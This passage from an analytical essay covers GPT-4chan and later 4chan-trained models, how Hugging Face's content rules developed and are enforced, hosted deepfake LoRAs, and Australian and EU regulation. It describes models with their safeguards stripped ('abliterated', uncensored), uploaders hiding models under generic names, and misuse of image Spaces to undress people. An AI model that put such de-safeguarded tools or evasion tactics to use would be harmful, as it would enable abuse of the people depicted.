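Vee nevertheless regards the result as a legitimate contribution, because a plainly toxic model's high score casts doubt on the test. I partly agree. The result is a good warning against ranking models by scores below chance, though the test's creators had already found that larger models did worse on it. Kilcher could also have made the point without releasing the model, as the critics Vee cites argued. Others would have needed the weights to check his figures, but he could have sent them to a few people.

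The same goes for the model's possible use in detecting hate speech. Kurenkov lists four earlier research projects that used language models to generate hate speech, mostly to improve detectors, and none of them released a model trained to produce it.

### Later models trained on 4chan

A later model allows a rough check on the TruthfulQA claim. frzr-labs trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a much more capable open model than GPT-J, on more than two million threads from the same /pol/ archive. The TruthfulQA score fell from 56.33 to 48.54 after this training, according to the model card, *Yotsuba*. The developers take this to mean that exposure to conspiracy theories and satire made the model worse at picking out facts.

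This is not a strict replication. The base model is different, the developers cleaned and reformatted the data, and they report MC2, whereas the best-known figure for GPT-4chan is MC1. Their explanation also isn't the only possible one. Perhaps the training made the model forget things, since Yotsuba did worse than Qwen on 12 of the 14 tests on the card, and its largest drop, from 36.30 to 27.78, was on a mathematics test unrelated to conspiracy theories. Forgetting would be consistent with both results, because it would raise the score of a model that began below chance and lower the score of one that began above it. Under either explanation, it is hard to maintain that training on 4chan makes models more truthful.

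Yotsuba's developers also handle access much as Oakden-Rayner wanted. They give out the weights case by case, and only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy they can verify. Their licence forbids showing the model's output to anyone who has not agreed to see it, which would rule out what Kilcher did on /pol/. But on the model card they invite visitors to try the model on the group's own website. Hugging Face at first did the opposite with GPT-4chan, switching off the demonstration and leaving the weights open.

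Other developers have been less careful. In early 2025 a user called v2ray released two models trained on 4chan posts, mostly from 2023. The smaller one, GPT4chan-8B, is fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In March 2025 v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B* listed the weights openly on the hub under a permissive licence, and the model card, *GPT4chan 8B*, showed 107 downloads in the previous month. Under the joke terms of service, users agree to donate their souls. The data leave out /pol/, as v2ray explained in *GPT4chan Series Release*, so these models are not straightforward successors to Kilcher's.

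The larger model's weights were still openly available in April 2026, according to the file list in v2ray's *GPT4chan-24B*, and the announcement linking to both models was still up that June. Hugging Face therefore seems not to have removed the series, although this does not show whether the smaller model's files are still there. v2ray said they made the models because nobody had seriously fine-tuned a model on 4chan for a long time after the original. If that is right, Kilcher was correct that others could build such a model, but few did for more than two years.

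## What Hugging Face's rules became and how they are enforced

When Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, its written rules on uploads were a few lines in its May 2021 terms of service. Content had to be lawful and not misleading, and the company could remove it "at our sole discretion, if we have a concern about your Content" (quoted in Gorwa and Veale). These terms allowed Hugging Face to block the model, but Kilcher could not have learned from them whether the company would accept a model like his.

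### From sole discretion to a list

Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022, two months after it blocked GPT-4chan. The policy separated "human" content, such as comments, from "technical" content, such as models and datasets. It set guidelines only for human content. The company asked users for feedback on how to handle technical content, so it still had no rule about models.

In June 2023 Hugging Face dropped the distinction and listed the kinds of content it restricts, regardless of form. The list included hate speech, harassment, content that "harms others", sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, all sexual content involving minors, malware and "coordinated or other inauthentic behavior". In less clear cases, staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. They might then restrict access.

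Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as a core value of the policy, meaning people's consent to what they see and to how others represent them. Kilcher ran his bots without the first kind of consent, since nobody on /pol/ had agreed to read machine-written posts, but he did so on another company's website.

Gorwa and Veale point out that the list mixes different standards. Some entries concern what something was designed to do, others concern how people have used it, and the frequent word "promotes" could mean either. GPT-4chan readily writes hate speech, but its model card recommended it for detecting hate speech. The 2023 list would have given Hugging Face a reason to block the model, but would not have made clear whether it had to.

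The GPT-4chan controversy clearly sped up gating, but its link to the written rules is less certain. Delangue said during the dispute that Hugging Face was working on its "ethical review" processes, and Gorwa and Veale write that the company put more effort into rules "following" the episode, which establishes the order of events but not the cause. The dispute probably had some influence on the August 2022 policy. The 2023 policy probably had several causes. Gorwa and Veale connect it with the hub's growth and the large generative models that leading labs were releasing there, while the company's announcement cites changes in technology and law and does not mention Kilcher's model.

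An easier case came up in the summer of 2023, after Mithril Security, a French company, uploaded an altered copy of GPT-J under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled it under its written rules, which restrict intentionally deceptive content. Staff did not have to predict how people would use the file, because the lookalike name was itself deceptive. GPT-4chan, by contrast, did not deceive the people who downloaded it.

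The policy in force in the autumn of 2026 is dated 10 April 2025. Restricted content is now "subject to immediate action", according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances, so it has kept some of its old discretion alongside the list of restricted content.

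### Why models are hard to judge

Gorwa and Veale's explanation of the difficulty is that a model both holds content and is a tool.

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, and researchers have found that GPT-J memorised at least 1% of its data. A hub that hosts such a model may therefore also be hosting some of that text, in a form that is hard to search. A model can also combine scattered facts about a person into a profile that appears nowhere in the data. GPT-4chan was trained on each /pol/ post only once, which limits memorisation, but users there repeatedly paste the same texts, so the model can probably reproduce some of them. This was a minor concern in 2022 because anyone could download the archive of posts.

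The harder problem was what people might do with the model. Gorwa and Veale write that a hub can judge a tool by its intended use, by misuse that has happened, or by its potential or likely use. They compare these approaches to legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

Intended use is the easiest to check, because moderators can read the model's title, description and card. GPT-4chan would probably have passed because Kilcher's card was cautious, and Delangue's first decision, to leave the model up, followed similar reasoning. But the uploader writes most of this evidence and can easily write a careful card for a harmful model.

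Judged by actual use, GPT-4chan had already failed before it was uploaded to Hugging Face, because Kilcher had used it to run bots on 4chan. But a model hub rarely learns of misuse so easily, and Kilcher's use was a limited guide to what others would do with the model, since he had not released the bots' code.

The strongest argument against GPT-4chan is its likely use, since it produces abuse by default and in the form of replies to particular people. But a hub that judged models by likely use without also considering marginal harm would have to reject most open models, since GPT-J needs only some cheap fine-tuning to do the same. Hugging Face eventually justified keeping the block on the grounds that no licence or gate could ensure the model was used only for research. That is a very strict version of the likely-use test, and applying it evenly would leave few models on the hub.

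### Reports, gates and blocks

Anyone can report a model from a menu on its page by picking a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and adding a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion, whereas reports about comments go to the company's moderators. A public report suits a dispute like the one over GPT-4chan, in which Kilcher could answer his critics and outsiders could follow the argument. It is a bad option for a woman whose complaint is about a model that makes nude pictures of her, since it would point readers to the file, but she can email the company instead.

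Hugging Face staff can ask the uploader to make changes, take the model out of the hub's rankings or tag it as not for all audiences, according to the policy excerpt kept by ConductAtlas. They can also disable or remove the model, restrict interactions, and suspend or close the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company's legal department or take the case to a certified out-of-court body, according to ConductAtlas.

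Gating is mostly up to the uploader. Uploaders can let the hub admit visitors automatically once they accept the terms and share their contact details, or they can approve each request by hand. For Meta's Llama 2 models, Hugging Face admitted only people whose email addresses were on a list supplied from outside the company.

Gorwa and Veale doubt that gating prevents much abuse if nobody checks identities. They suggest that the procedure may be closer to "friction theatre" because hubs do not verify contact details. Small developers also have little time or reason to vet applicants. Vetting can fail too. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers, but somebody soon put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

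Still, there is a case for friction over removal. It leaves a model available to people who study hate speech, and terms are easier to enforce against a user who clicked to accept them than against one who merely had the chance to read them. Friction also deters people who act on impulse, though how much that helps depends on the abuse. Flooding a forum takes planning, and someone prepared to write a bot will also make up an email address to get access. Making a fake nude takes one photograph and a minute, so even a small obstacle might stop some people. For a model like GPT-4chan, gating with real checks would probably have been better than removal, but gating without them would have been little better than open access.

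Hugging Face has also promoted licences that forbid particular uses, and it restricts content that breaches them. Gorwa and Veale think this leaves the company moderating under many inconsistent sets of private rules. Enforcing licences would not have helped with GPT-4chan in 2022, because GPT-J's licence sets no such limits on use.

### What the company removes

Image models have been the hardest test of the written rules so far. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the image-model hub Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Its users organised on Discord to save the models, and by July more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Most imitated female celebrities. The uploaders gave the models names like "LORA" or "Test model", and a separate website identified each one.

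Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its policy at the time banned sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbade models of real people. The 2023 list had restricted content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which might have covered such models if the company had kept that wording and read it broadly. Two of the files imitated Vladimir Putin, which shows why a hub might hesitate to ban every likeness of a real person.

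The disguise was fairly weak. Visitors to the separate website could find a model by its hash, an identifier computed from a file's contents. Two researchers at the University of Zurich had compiled the hashes of the models that Civitai deleted. An exact copy has the same hash, so Hugging Face could have checked its own files against such a list.

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified dozens of models on the site whose filenames made their pornographic purpose explicit. It also found one that produced sexual images of a teenage-looking actress and had been up for almost five months. Many of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that fine-tune a larger model. A Hugging Face spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. After Transformer sent the links, Hugging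 Face removed some of the models but left others up and did not ban the main uploaders.

Here, Hugging Face failed to apply its existing rules. Under any of Gorwa and Veale's three tests, a file whose name indicates pornography of a particular actress is a much easier case than GPT-4chan, which had an argument for research use and no known victim. But GPT-4chan had a famous uploader and caused a public controversy, while the LoRAs were in obscure folders among many others.

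Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports a more recent count of text models whose makers have removed their safeguards. In July 2026 the hub had more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", uncensored or "heretic", roughly one in 450 of the models there. Uploaders choose these tags, so the count misses unlabelled models. It also includes many that people may want for harmless purposes such as fiction. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks.

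That removal fits the intended-use test, but the company's practice looks less consistent overall. It removed some openly labelled files after journalists sent it links, but it left others in place. GPT4chan-24B, whose name openly refers to 4chan, was still available in April 2026. Outside attention seems to predict removal better than the wording of the rules does.

### Australia's duty on uploaders

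In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the hub to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. The new terms require uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

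The duty comes from eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which has a category for "model distribution platforms". These are services that let users upload models and have making models available as one of their purposes. Such a platform must include the duty in its terms and enforce it appropriately once it learns of a breach. If a case goes to court, the platform must produce evidence of what it did. Penalties run up to A$49.5 million.

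On the likeliest reading, the duty binds all Hugging Face users by contract, but the Australian regulator can act only on the part of the service that reaches Australians. eSafety said that the duty covers "all account holders", and repeated this in *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), a brief for a parliamentary hearing. The clause itself addresses "you" and names no country, although ConductAtlas's label for it refers to "Australian users". The standard applies only to the service as provided to people in Australia.

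The policy is dated April 2025 but contains a clause that eSafety announced as new in November 2025. Hugging Face may have added the clause without changing the date. It may also have adopted the clause in April, in which case eSafety announced it late or was describing a later change. The first explanation is simpler and fits eSafety's phrase "from now on".

The duty might apply to a model like GPT-4chan. The Australian definition of pro-terror material includes text that praises a terrorist act when there is a substantial risk that the praise will lead someone to commit one. A model trained on /pol/ could plausibly learn to write such text, and the researchers who condemned Kilcher's bots had linked the board to the Buffalo shooting. But the standard does not cover ordinary racist abuse, and it leaves open whether a warning on a model card would count as an appropriate step.

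Other hubs have been less willing to be classed as model distribution platforms. GitHub told eSafety in May 2025 that it was not one, partly because it blocks files larger than 100 MiB. In emails published in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), officials replied that it did not matter whether GitHub was "ill-suited" to distributing models if users could upload them. GitHub forbids projects that are designed for or encourage using AI to make child abuse material, extremist propaganda or intimate images without consent. It judges each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. Gorwa and Veale compared eleven hubs in November 2023 and found that only Hugging Face and GitHub had policies that explicitly covered more than the use of models and their output.

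### The 2026 report and European law

The European Commission took an interest in Hugging Face after a report on its Spaces, web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) wrote the report, *Unmoderated by Design*, for the non-profit AI Forensics. They used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked users' requests. The researchers then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a woman, and seven undressed her on request.

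For a week, they also ran their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise a person in the user's picture, nearly always a woman. About fifty of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. That is doubtful, since someone who gets an error may reword the request and be counted twice. It is also unclear how many pictures showed real people. But even a much lower share would mean that visitors with no technical skill regularly try to use these pages for abuse. For intimate images, the browser page may be a greater risk than the model's weights, though the reverse was true of GPT-4chan.

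Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but reportedly said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked the company in a letter of 30 July 2026 whether it had ever tried to do so (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Spaces run code that users write, which makes a universal filter hard to build. Hugging Face could still require a filter in the most popular image-editing Spaces, and a few developers already use a free checker that came with the image model Stable Diffusion.

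The Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). The Commission cited the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and parts of the AI Act that were about to take effect. France's High Commissioner for Children also referred the matter to the Commission and to two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

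Under the Digital Services Act, a hub can become liable for illegal content if it knows about a specific item and does not act quickly. It must also apply its own terms proportionately, explain removals and let users appeal. The heaviest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Gorwa and Veale thought in 2023 that Hugging Face probably had fewer. The Act mostly leaves the definition of illegal content to national law, as Commission vice-president Virkkunen (2026) told the European Parliament. Those definitions are of little help in judging a model, which may generate illegal text on request without containing any.

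In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It would take effect on 2 December 2026 if the EU's member states adopt it in the Council. The Next Web objects that such bans target apps and leave the underlying models online for the next developer. A Space is close to an app, so the ban might apply to its author, but it is less clear what it would require of the hub. The ban does not cover hateful text, so a European hub that received GPT-4chan today would still have to decide whether to host it mainly under its own rules.
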